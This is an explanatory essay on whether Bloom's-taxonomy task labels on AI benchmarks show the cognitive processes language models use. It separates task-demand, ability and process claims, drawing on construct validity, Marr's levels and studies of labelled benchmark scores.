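# Whether benchmark task labels show what cognitive processes language models use

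## What a task label is and three claims it can support

A task label is a word, such as "remember" or "analyse", that the makers of an AI test attach to a task to name a mental operation. The words come from human psychology and education. Researchers who test language models use them to group questions and report a score for each group, for example 80 per cent on the "analyse" questions. The label could describe the task, the model's abilities, or the process the model uses to reach its answers. Whether the score measures how well the model analyses depends on which of these the label describes.

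A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

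A benchmark is a standardised test for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a task and a scoring rule that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

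### Where the labels come from

Many task labels come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals that Benjamin Bloom and four co-authors published in 1956. David Krathwohl, one of the four, explains in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that Bloom hoped to save universities some of the labour of writing yearly exams by letting them swap questions. To share questions, universities needed an agreed way to identify the goal each one measures.

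A goal of this kind has a verb and a noun, as in "the student should remember the law of supply and demand." When Krathwohl and others revised the taxonomy in 2001, they turned the verbs into six categories of cognitive process, ordered roughly from simple to complex. The definitions below follow Krathwohl, and the example tasks are invented.

| Category | Definition | Example task |
|---|---|---|
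| Remember | Retrieving relevant knowledge from long-term memory | Name the capital of Peru |
| Understand | Working out the meaning of a spoken, written or graphic message | Put a paragraph about Peru into your own words |
| Apply | Carrying out a procedure in a given situation | Use a map's scale to find the distance from Lima to Cusco |
| Analyse | Breaking material into parts and finding how they relate to each other and to the whole | Find which parts of a speech about Lima support its main claim |
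| Evaluate | Judging by criteria and standards | Check a plan to move the capital against a list of requirements |
| Create | Putting elements together into a new and coherent whole | Draw up an original plan for a new capital |

The nouns became four types of knowledge: factual (the basic elements of a subject), conceptual (how those elements fit together), procedural (how to do something) and metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own).

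In some projects, human annotators or a model label existing questions by comparing them with the list of definitions. In others, the label comes first. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent a description of each level and had it write problems to fit.

Labelling instructions can differ in ways that change the label. *RouterArena* (2025) had a model pick the level that best matched the "cognitive process required to answer" each question, and choose the highest level if several applied. *STEMVerse* (2026) told its labelling model to choose the primary level instead. For example, a question might ask students to compare two electrical circuits in detail and then say which one meets a safety standard. It would be labelled "evaluate" under the first rule and could well be labelled "analyse" under the second.

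Benchmarks then report results by label. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026) contains 7,747 questions about images, in English and Arabic, with 2,948 labelled "remember" and 499 labelled "apply". Its charts show each model's performance on all six levels.

The labelling prompts in both RouterArena and STEMVerse give the labeller a question but not a model's response to it. The label can still be wrong about the question, and the taxonomy's creators warned about classifying test items. Even if the label is right, a person might go on to make any of three quite different claims.

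### One question, three claims

Take the question "What is the capital of Peru?", which carries the label "remember", and a model that answers "Lima".

The demand claim is that a task cannot be done properly without a certain operation. Here the claim is that nobody can answer properly without retrieving a stored fact, since the wording of the question does not give the answer away. A person can check this by studying the question and the test conditions, without running a model. The conditions matter because a test-taker given four options, three of them cities in Europe, can get to Lima by elimination, and a model that can search the web does not need to have stored the fact. The taxonomy itself divides "remember" into recognising and recalling. Richard Mayer, who worked on the revision with Krathwohl, illustrates recognising with a multiple-choice question about Colombia's exports, and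 recalling with the open question of who wrote *The Charge of the Light Brigade*.

The word "properly" also matters in the demand claim, because a lucky guess can produce the right answer without any recall. A task can therefore demand an operation that a particular correct answer did not involve.

The ability claim is that a model can reliably do tasks of a certain kind, including new ones. The demand claim does not support it, because the demand claim could be true of every question in a benchmark that no model can pass. One correct answer about Peru is also very little evidence of ability. The evaluator needs a fair sample of countries, including obscure ones, several wordings of the question, and some check that the test and its answers were not in the model's training data. Evaluators often skip this work. In their review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, Bean and colleagues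 found that 12.3 per cent took their questions only from datasets that were at hand, and that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, where the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers nonetheless often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

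A label can also mislead about which tasks belong together. Bloom's original taxonomy assumed that students must master each simpler category before the next, so a good score on "analyse" would imply that they had mastered "remember". *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reports that language models did not consistently follow this order. On questions about teaching, "remember", "understand" and "apply" were all significantly harder for the models than "analyse". On questions about diet, "remember" and "apply" were easier than "analyse", as the taxonomy predicts. Evaluators therefore have to test each level in each subject where they want to claim an ability.

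The process claim is that a model reaches its answers by a certain sequence of internal operations. In the example, the claim is that the model retrieved a stored link between Peru and Lima. Correct answers about capitals can support the ability claim without establishing the process claim, because the model might reach "Lima" another way, such as by producing the city name that appears most often near the country's name.

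Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found this problem in research meant to study recall. In their example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact or may be going by the Swedish-sounding name. They examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalls facts. They judged 510 of them likely to rest on shortcuts like the one about names, and 365 to concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They then built separate sets of examples for exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork, measured which internal states mattered for the prediction in each case, and found different patterns. Newer models may well recall more and guess less than these old ones, but a correct answer alone would still not show which process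 produced it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. A construct is a property that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of that property. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, stress that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores rather than to the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Likewise, a labelled benchmark's score may be used to support all three claims but be good evidence for only one.

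The professional standards that Sireci and Benítez follow list five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, the processes by which people respond, the internal structure of the scores, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of testing. Listing content separately from response processes matches the distinction between demand and process. For content, experts read the questions and judge what they measure. Teachers who did this for an adult reading test found 73 per cent of the items adequate and marked the rest for revision or removal. For response processes, researchers have to study people as they answer, through interviews, response times or eye movements.

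In one of their examples, a quality-of-life survey asked people in Spain and the Netherlands to rate how important family was to them. Interviews showed that the Spanish respondents were thinking of parents and other relatives, while the Dutch were mostly thinking of their own household, because the Dutch word *gezin* covers only the nuclear family. Two people could therefore give the same rating after considering different things, which experts can miss when they read the question.

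Benchmark makers do not always offer any of these kinds of evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 per cent of the articles in their review presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. They also observe that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. For example, repeating a memorised solution would not count as reasoning even if every line were correct.

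### What a system computes and how it computes it

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used a cash register to illustrate a distinction that helps clarify the process claim. One question is what the machine computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. We can work out from these conditions that the operation must be addition without knowing how the machinery works.

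One can then ask how the register adds, that is, in what form it holds the numbers and what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it runs on them. It might use decimal digits and add column by column, carrying whenever a column passes nine, or it might work in binary. Marr's remaining level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

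Correct answers are evidence about what a system computes, but the process claim is about how the system computes it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to several critics of using language models as a guide to human language, reports that Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, all use Marr's version of this distinction to argue that a model could match what people do with sentences without using the same algorithm.

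Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, use Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The paper applies this distinction to Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. But it often predicts the same choices when testers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

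The process behind a model's correct answers matters in practice to anyone using it, because a benchmark tests only a small part of what the model may later be asked. The process would not matter for two cash registers that always add correctly, since their totals would never differ. Suppose one model has stored pairs of countries and capitals, and another names the city that appears most often alongside the country in its training text. Both could easily get full marks on a test covering Peru, France, Japan and Egypt. Asked for the capital of Australia, the first will answer Canberra and the second will probably answer Sydney.

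The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a study in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours. The street map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers, so the high score on ordinary routes had not shown that the models knew the city's layout. In the same study, a model trained on randomly generated games of Othello passed the tests for a coherent picture of the board, while one trained on human championship games failed them. A model can therefore learn a coherent picture of its domain, but an evaluator has to test unfamiliar cases to find out whether it has.

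What benchmark performance reveals about the cognition of language models remains "highly disputed", according to Keller and Eisenmann. Three positions differ on what a model's success on tasks labelled "remember" or "analyse" shows about how it got its answers. The first, represented by Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, is that the label describes what the task requires and leaves open how any system does it. The second is that scores on labelled tasks describe the model itself and give a profile of its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The third, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends in one form, is that words like "reasoning" can be applied to a model only when a network of related evidence supports them, rather than just a single score.

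## The view that labels describe only the task

A researcher who makes only the demand claim can label a task "analyse" without any theory of how language models work. The label describes the task, so it would be the same if the test-taker were a student or an ordinary database program. Todorovikj, Meyer and Martin (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Graph Tasks in LLM Benchmarks Using Cognitive Complexity Frameworks*, label nine tasks this way and state explicitly that the labels describe only the tasks.

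### Nine tasks about knowledge graphs

*LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that the nine tasks come from, which tests how well language models read, write, repair and query knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. In the fact "Anne knows Bob", Anne and Bob are nodes, and "knows" is an edge from Anne to Bob. RDF is a standard format for these graphs, and SPARQL is a language for querying them.

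Todorovikj and colleagues describe each task by its cognitive process, type of knowledge, and relational complexity. The first two categories come from the revised Bloom's taxonomy. Relational complexity comes from developmental and comparative psychology and measures how many things and relations someone has to process at the same time.

| Task | What the model has to do | Cognitive process | Knowledge | Relational complexity |
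|---|---|---|---|---|
| RdfFriendCount | Find the node with the most incoming edges | Apply | Procedural | Low |
| RdfConnectionExplainStatic | Find the shortest connection between two nodes | Understand, analyse | Conceptual | Medium |
| Text2SparqlList | Turn a question in everyday language into a SPARQL query | Understand, create | Conceptual, procedural | Low |

In a graph of who knows whom, RdfFriendCount amounts to finding the person whom the most people know, which a test-taker can do by counting the edges that point at each person. The task is labelled "apply" because this is a known procedure, and its complexity is "low" because it deals with one simple relation at a time. To connect Anne with Carla, a test-taker may have to combine several edges, such as from Anne to Bob, from Bob to his employer and from the employer to Carla. Todorovikj and colleagues use "analyse" for tasks that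 involve recognising or breaking down relationships like these, especially when several steps have to fit together. They define "create" as generating new content, so Text2SparqlList gets that label because its output is a new query. Its complexity is low because the queries in this benchmark tend to need only one pattern of two things and a relation.

The labels state the minimum needed to answer successfully. A model that lists every edge in the graph and checks its count twice has done more than "apply" requires, but that doesn't make the label wrong. The label would be wrong if some method solved the task without carrying out any procedure.

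Todorovikj and colleagues borrow their terms from psychology but "do not claim that LLMs engage in these processes in a human sense". They say they assess how far the models' outputs reflect behaviour consistent with such operations, but their paper contains no model outputs. It characterises the tasks, and its labels could all be correct even if nobody had ever run a model on those tasks.

The benchmark's scoring also does not measure how the model reaches its answer. In one task, the model gets an RDF file with syntax errors and has up to three attempts to repair it. The combined score gives a weight of 0.7 to whether the repaired file contains the right facts, 0.2 to whether its syntax is valid and 0.1 to how closely its text resembles the expected file.

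### Capabilities, not processes

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, applies a similar restriction to measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It reviews nine definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them, the first of which is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes".

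Morris and colleagues start from Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a person can tell a machine's conversation from a human's. They reject that test as a measure of AGI, partly because it often shows how easy people are to fool. But they agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it can think, and they consider capabilities easier to measure and more important for judging a system's effects. A system could therefore qualify as AGI without thinking or understanding in a human-like way. They also point out that the networks behind language models succeed without learning as humans do, so a definition that required brain-like processes could exclude systems that meet all its other requirements.

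The principle partly reflected the limits of the tools available at the time. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, may one day make processes measurable, and that future definitions of AGI might then use those measurements.

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which applies the principle to psychological labels. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and suppressing habitual responses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The taxonomy focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so", and the paper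 cites Marr for this distinction.

The proposed protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test an AI system on many tasks for each cognitive faculty, ideally using unpublished questions. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

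This protocol produces claims about a system's abilities as well as about what tasks demand, because the percentage describes the system. Burnell and colleagues therefore go further than Todorovikj and colleagues, who label only the tasks. Both groups decline to make claims about which cognitive processes the system uses.

### What the restriction makes possible

A set of labels can show what a benchmark leaves out before anyone runs a model. Eight of the nine knowledge-graph tasks are labelled "understand", none is labelled "remember" or "evaluate", and none has high relational complexity. Todorovikj and colleagues suggest tasks to fill the gaps, such as listing SPARQL's reserved words from memory or picking the most efficient of several queries. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Along with the framework,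 Burnell and Kelly (2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*) announced a hackathon with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Anyone who disputes these gaps has to argue about the tasks but doesn't need to consider how models work internally.

The restriction also lets evaluators compare very different systems. Psychologists often divide human memory into short-term and long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues regard these as mechanisms of the human brain that may have no counterpart in a machine. They ask instead how well a system keeps track of information over time, a question that applies to a person, a language model or a language model attached to a database. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so evaluators could not test many of them if they had to identify the mechanism first.

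If labels describe only the task, evaluators also don't have to commit to a theory of cognition. Researchers still disagree about much of human cognition, and Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that humans lack. If "memory" meant a particular mechanism, evaluators would have to revise old results whenever the theory of that mechanism changed.

One objection is that the process matters for unfamiliar questions. The model that gives the right capitals for Peru and France, for example, would probably name Sydney as the capital of Australia. A defender of the restriction can reply that the test should have included Australia. Burnell and colleagues ask for unpublished questions, several formats and a range of difficulty for this sort of reason. With enough variety, a model that names the most frequently mentioned city will lose marks, and nobody has to look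 inside it to detect the problem. This is a good reply for the cases the test covers, but no test covers every case that will come up in use.

### Where process comes back in

Todorovikj and colleagues end by hoping that their labels will help researchers understand the "types of processes the models succeed or struggle with". If "processes" means internal operations, the sentence goes beyond their disclaimer. More charitably, it means kinds of task, and the sentence is about what the models can do. But nine tasks are too few to show that, since only one is labelled "analyse".

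Most of the tasks also have two process labels. A model that fails Text2SparqlList may have misread the question or written a bad query, and the labels do not show which. It may also have failed for a reason that neither label covers. In an example dialogue from the repair task, the model first replies correctly that a dot is missing but leaves out the repaired file the instructions asked for. It supplies the file on its second attempt. If the benchmark allowed only one attempt, the model would have failed a task labelled "understand" and "apply" even though it had found the error.

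*Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a longer article on the same benchmark by an overlapping team, lists among its contributions a description of "capabilities that an LLM needs to have" to solve the tasks. This wording describes a requirement on the model rather than on the task. An anonymous reviewer of the article remarked that SPARQL engines, the ordinary software for running such queries, already do some of these tasks more reliably than language models, which casts doubt on that shift. One such task is Sparql2AnswerList, labelled with the processes "understand" and "apply", in which the test-taker gets a small graph and a query and has to return the results.

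If understanding is a minimal requirement of that task, then either the SPARQL engine understands the query or the label is wrong. Todorovikj and colleagues can accept that the engine understands, because they define "understand" as interpreting given information, structures or queries, and programmers readily say that software interprets a query. But on that definition, the label doesn't indicate how a system does the task, and a high score on "understand" means much less than most people would assume.

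Burnell and colleagues' definitions are harder to reconcile with their principle. They define attention as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular stimuli, information or thoughts, and metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. They write that planning can be broadly construed as building up and pruning a decision tree. All of these definitions describe what happens inside the system. Under reasoning, they add that "automatic pattern matching" would typically not count. If two systems gave identical answers to every logic problem, one by applying rules and the other by matching patterns, only the first would be reasoning on this definition, although the two would differ only in how they reached their answers.

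People who use the framework have also taken its labels to describe processes. *Gubernaut* (2026) presents software that regulates AI agents and calls the DeepMind framework "mechanism-agnostic". It then classes the software's monitoring-and-control loop as metacognition and its inhibition mechanism as an executive function, while stating that the software adds no capability. These labels name parts of the software and don't depend on the percentage of humans that a system outperforms.

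### Defining labels by input and output

The best reply is that a psychological word can be defined strictly by behaviour, whatever it suggests in ordinary speech. Morris and colleagues already treat metacognition partly this way when they cite knowing when to ask for help as an example.

Confidence calibration, which Burnell and colleagues list under metacognition, is an example. A well-calibrated system gets about 80 per cent of answers right when it claims to be 80 per cent sure, and likewise at other levels of confidence. An evaluator needs only the questions, the answers and the stated confidence to check this. A hackathon winner's post, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, raises the worry that a model's stated confidence may have no bearing on what it goes on to do, and proposes betting games instead. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses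 three and declining to answer earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points by answering. That is positive only when *p* is above 0.75, so a model that answers is acting as if it were more than 75 per cent sure. The evaluator can narrow this figure down by changing the penalty. The calculation assumes that the model is trying to maximise its average score, but it doesn't require a theory of how the model arrives at its confidence.

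The same approach works for other labels. The definitions below paraphrase Burnell and colleagues, and the tests are simple illustrations.

| Label | Definition | Test by input and output | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | State a fact, then ask for it much later | How the system stored the fact |
| Attention | Focusing cognitive resources on particular stimuli, information or thoughts | Compare scores with and without irrelevant text | Whether the system ignored the text or processed all of it and answered correctly anyway |
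| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking | Change the goal halfway and see whether the strategy changes | Whether the system's way of thinking changed |
| Confidence calibration | Estimating accurately how likely a response is to be correct | Compare confidence with accuracy | Whether the system monitored its own processing |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences | Reword problems while keeping their logic the same | Whether the system applied principles or matched very general patterns |

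The hackathon winner's entry on executive functions included a test much like the one for flexibility. The player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal shifts partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. The game scores only moves, so the model got no credit for noticing the mistake.

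If labels describe only the task, "memory" loses almost none of its meaning, because its definition already describes a result. "Calibration" loses more. A model might learn in training that its answers to questions about obscure towns are usually wrong, and lower its confidence on those questions. It could become well calibrated on them without monitoring its own processing, so its score would support a claim about calibration but not the broader claim that it knows its own cognitive processes. "Reasoning" loses its contrast with pattern matching, because a pattern matcher that passes every version of a test of inputs and outputs would count as reasoning.

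Burnell and colleagues could try to keep the exclusion by treating it as a condition of the test. They do something similar with memory, where they observe that a system which can search the internet for historical events no longer shows that it remembers them. The evaluator can turn this seemingly process-based judgement into a rule about the test by switching off web access, but can't switch off pattern matching inside a network. Even if a model solves problems on which the known shortcuts fail, it may be using one that nobody has thought of.

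One label in the taxonomy, "thought generation", cannot be restated as a description of a task. It refers to the ability to generate internal thoughts that guide decisions, and Burnell and colleagues concede that thoughts are by definition internal and may be impossible to evaluate. A written reasoning trace does not solve this problem, because it is another of the model's outputs.

According to a participant's account in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the hackathon's premise was that current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from its training data. Unpublished problems can show whether a model can solve new problems. But a label defined by input and output cannot show which process the model used, because the label applies equally to any process that produces the right output.

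## The view that labelled scores describe the model

Many researchers want to use labelled benchmarks to learn about the model as well as the tasks. They average a model's scores over all the tasks with the same label and present the averages as a profile, which might describe the model as good at remembering facts and weaker at analysing them. *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) presents such a profile, based on benchmarks already in wide use.

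### Sorting 43 tasks by level

Huber and Niklaus objected that average scores can hide a model's weaknesses. GPT-4 got about 89 per cent of answers right on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, but only 48 per cent on one of them, identifying the type of error in a translation from German. They proposed reporting scores by cognitive ability instead of as an overall average.

The study used 43 tasks from benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models. Of these, 27 came from BIG-Bench Hard and nine from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions written for people. The other seven were whole benchmarks, such as GSM8K. Two annotators with expertise in computer science but no training in education labelled every task independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They labelled one task "remember", 11 "understand", 15 "apply", 16 "analyse"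 and none "evaluate" or "create".

To see whether others would choose the same labels, Huber and Niklaus had four language models label 20 questions from each task and took each model's most frequent answer. They compared these labels with the human ones using a form of Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tasks on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. If two people agree on 70 of 100 tasks and would agree on 40 by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

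Huber and Niklaus measured the agreement between the human labels and each model's labels with weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring levels, such as "understand" and "apply", as less serious than one between "remember" and "create". Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. For cognitive processes, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 and averaged 0.63, so the disagreement was about 37 per cent of what chance would produce. For types of knowledge, the average was only 0.31, so the disagreement was about 69 per cent of what chance would produce.

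They also trained a small language model to assign Bloom levels, using 21,380 labelled learning objectives. On objectives it had not seen, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On the benchmark tasks, however, its agreement with the human annotators and the other models never exceeded 0.04, and Huber and Niklaus dropped it. They suggest that agreement was low because learning objectives are abstract, whereas benchmark tasks are specific problems to solve.

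All of these figures compare one set of labels with another, so even a kappa of 1 would not show how any model solves the tasks. An average of 0.63 suggests that people and models interpret the levels fairly similarly. This gives some support to the demand claim, although labellers can agree and still be wrong.

### From scores to thinking

Huber and Niklaus then averaged the scores of several models at each level. The table shows their results for the three models they tested on the full range of benchmarks. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores matter here only because of what Huber and Niklaus inferred from them.

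| Level | Number of tasks | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Understand | 11 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Apply | 15 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Analyse | 16 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

They conclude that models generally do better at the lower levels and may be weak in "higher-order thinking skills". The table only partly supports this. The "remember" score comes from a single task, in which the model counts things listed in the question, such as a fish, a bear and a frog. Claude 3 Haiku had its lowest score there. All three models did better on "apply" than on "understand", and Llama 3 did so by a large margin (0.79 against 0.68). The clearest remaining pattern is that every model did worse on "analyse" than on "understand" or "apply".

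The results behind the "analyse" averages are also very uneven. In three of the tasks, the model has to work out the order of some objects from clues, and these tasks differ only in the number of objects. Llama 3 scored 0.98 with three objects, 0.01 with five and 0.66 with seven. Random guessing among five possible answers would score about 0.20, so the 0.01 probably reflects the form of the model's answers or a fault in the grading. Huber and Niklaus had Llama 3 grade the answers. They found no errors in a small sample they checked by hand, but say they cannot guarantee the scores are accurate.

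Llama 3 scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.22 on three other "analyse" tasks with only two possible answers, where guessing would give 0.50. Without these four tasks, its average for "analyse" would be 0.76 instead of 0.59. Some of its "understand" scores look equally odd, including 0.22 for choosing which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Averaging by level therefore hides differences between tasks just as averaging over a whole benchmark does, unless statistical tests show that tasks with the same label belong together.

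The larger problem is what Huber and Niklaus infer from the scores. They first connect tasks with the cognitive abilities that the tasks "require", which is a demand claim. They then measure how well models do at each level. With enough suitable tasks, this could support an ability claim. But they also say that the results reveal the "types of learning and thinking LLMs excel at". Taken literally, this is a process claim, because it is about the thinking that models do. Their only evidence for it is the same labels and scores.

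The phrase may just be shorthand for types of task. When Huber and Niklaus discuss metacognition, they write that in current models "there is no real cognition to speak of". Elsewhere, though, they treat the levels as descriptions of what happens in a model. They suggest that models could do better at the lower levels of the taxonomy because learning to predict the next word belongs there. This explanation works only if labels such as "remember" name operations that the model learns in training. A simpler possibility is that the "analyse" tasks were harder for other reasons. They include GPQA, a set of science questions meant to be difficult even for experts, on which GPT-4 scored 0.41.

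### Later profiles

*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, does something similar with medical questions. It tests models from six families at three levels inspired by Bloom: basic knowledge, applying knowledge more fully, and solving problems in clinical scenarios. Scores fell significantly from level to level, and model size mattered more at the higher levels. These results are useful to a hospital choosing a model. But the paper's summary for general readers calls them levels of "thinking" and suggests helping models to "think more like doctors". The fall in scores does not show that a lack of doctor-like thinking caused the errors. A model could fail on a clinical scenario because it missed one detail in a long description, and it could improve without thinking any more like a doctor.

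*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* uses questions about images to diagnose what it calls the "cognitive profiles" of models, and reports that the best models are strong in understanding and much weaker in factual recall and creative synthesis. The meaning of this profile depends on the tasks behind each label. Much of its "remember" category consists of recognising things in a picture, such as animals, logos and traffic signs, whereas Huber and Niklaus's only "remember" task is counting items in a sentence. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other, so its "remember" score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

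The "create" questions are multiple-choice. For example, a model may have to pick the ending that best fits a poem's rhyme and story. The benchmark's makers call this "discriminative creativity" and describe it as a prerequisite for producing new work. A low score shows that a model often picks the wrong ending, but a model that picks well might still write bad poems. The makers are more careful about the order of the levels. They designed the advanced tasks to build on the basic ones, as in Bloom's taxonomy, but they do not assume that models progress as people do.

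### Using the levels to deny an ability

Researchers also use the taxonomy to argue that models lack certain abilities. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, a position paper that first appeared in May 2025, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) argue that language models reach "understand" but not "apply". Their claim covers models that work with text alone, not agents or models with tools.

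They argue that a model solves a task by extending patterns from its training data, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant ones. They call this context-directed extrapolation, and it goes beyond repeating memorised text. When they gave Llama 3 the examples "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", it completed "8 + 3 =" with 12, so it had picked up the unusual rule of adding one to each sum. In other work, models that had read a definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity, could interpret new uses of it.

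Bonial and colleagues require more than this for "apply". A student who learns what a verb is and then recognises familiar verbs has understood the idea, whereas a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language has applied it, because nobody has pointed out which words belong together. Bonial and colleagues argue that models fail at this second kind of task. For example, models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. On a test of recognising social blunders in short stories, the best models scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven averaged 0.82.

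These results are better evidence about process than an average score for each level. If a model adds well in base 10 and badly in base 9, it probably relies partly on familiar sums. Bonial and colleagues also say it would count against their account if a model still performed at the "apply" level after testers changed the task so that patterns from training could not help.

Their claim that models reach no higher than "understand" is harder to defend. They infer from it that "evaluate" and "create" are out of reach too, because each level of the taxonomy relies on the ones below. But their results on the questions about teaching showed that models do not consistently follow that order. The evidence is also old, since the best scores on the social test came from Flan-T5, a family of models from 2022. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading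 models are increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs, a skill that is difficult to place below "apply".

Llama 3's score of 0.79 on "apply" in Huber and Niklaus's study does not refute the ceiling, because Bonial and colleagues use the word differently. Huber and Niklaus's "apply" tasks include primary-school word problems and putting words in alphabetical order. A model could do these by following familiar patterns, so Bonial and colleagues would not accept them as evidence that it can apply knowledge to something new.

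### Can behaviour show that a model understands?

People who read scores as a profile of the model could argue that they don't need to know what process it uses. We don't examine other people's brains before saying that they understand something, so perhaps we can also say that a model understands something if it behaves in the right way.

Interpretationism is a philosophical version of this idea. It holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, gave the example of a chess computer. The easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and this works even for someone who has never seen the program. Millière and Buckner describe how Lederman and Mahowald extend the idea to language models. A model can draw a picture out of typed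 characters and invent a name for one part of the picture. To do this, it seems to need an intention to refer to that part. If attributing the intention best explains the behaviour, then on this view the model has it.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Their argument starts from ordinary observations. They say that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers Paris. It can also suggest plans for a weekend there, and if it names the wrong author of a book, it accepts the correction and changes its answer.

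They then argue that mental abilities come connected:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what the words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs about it.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
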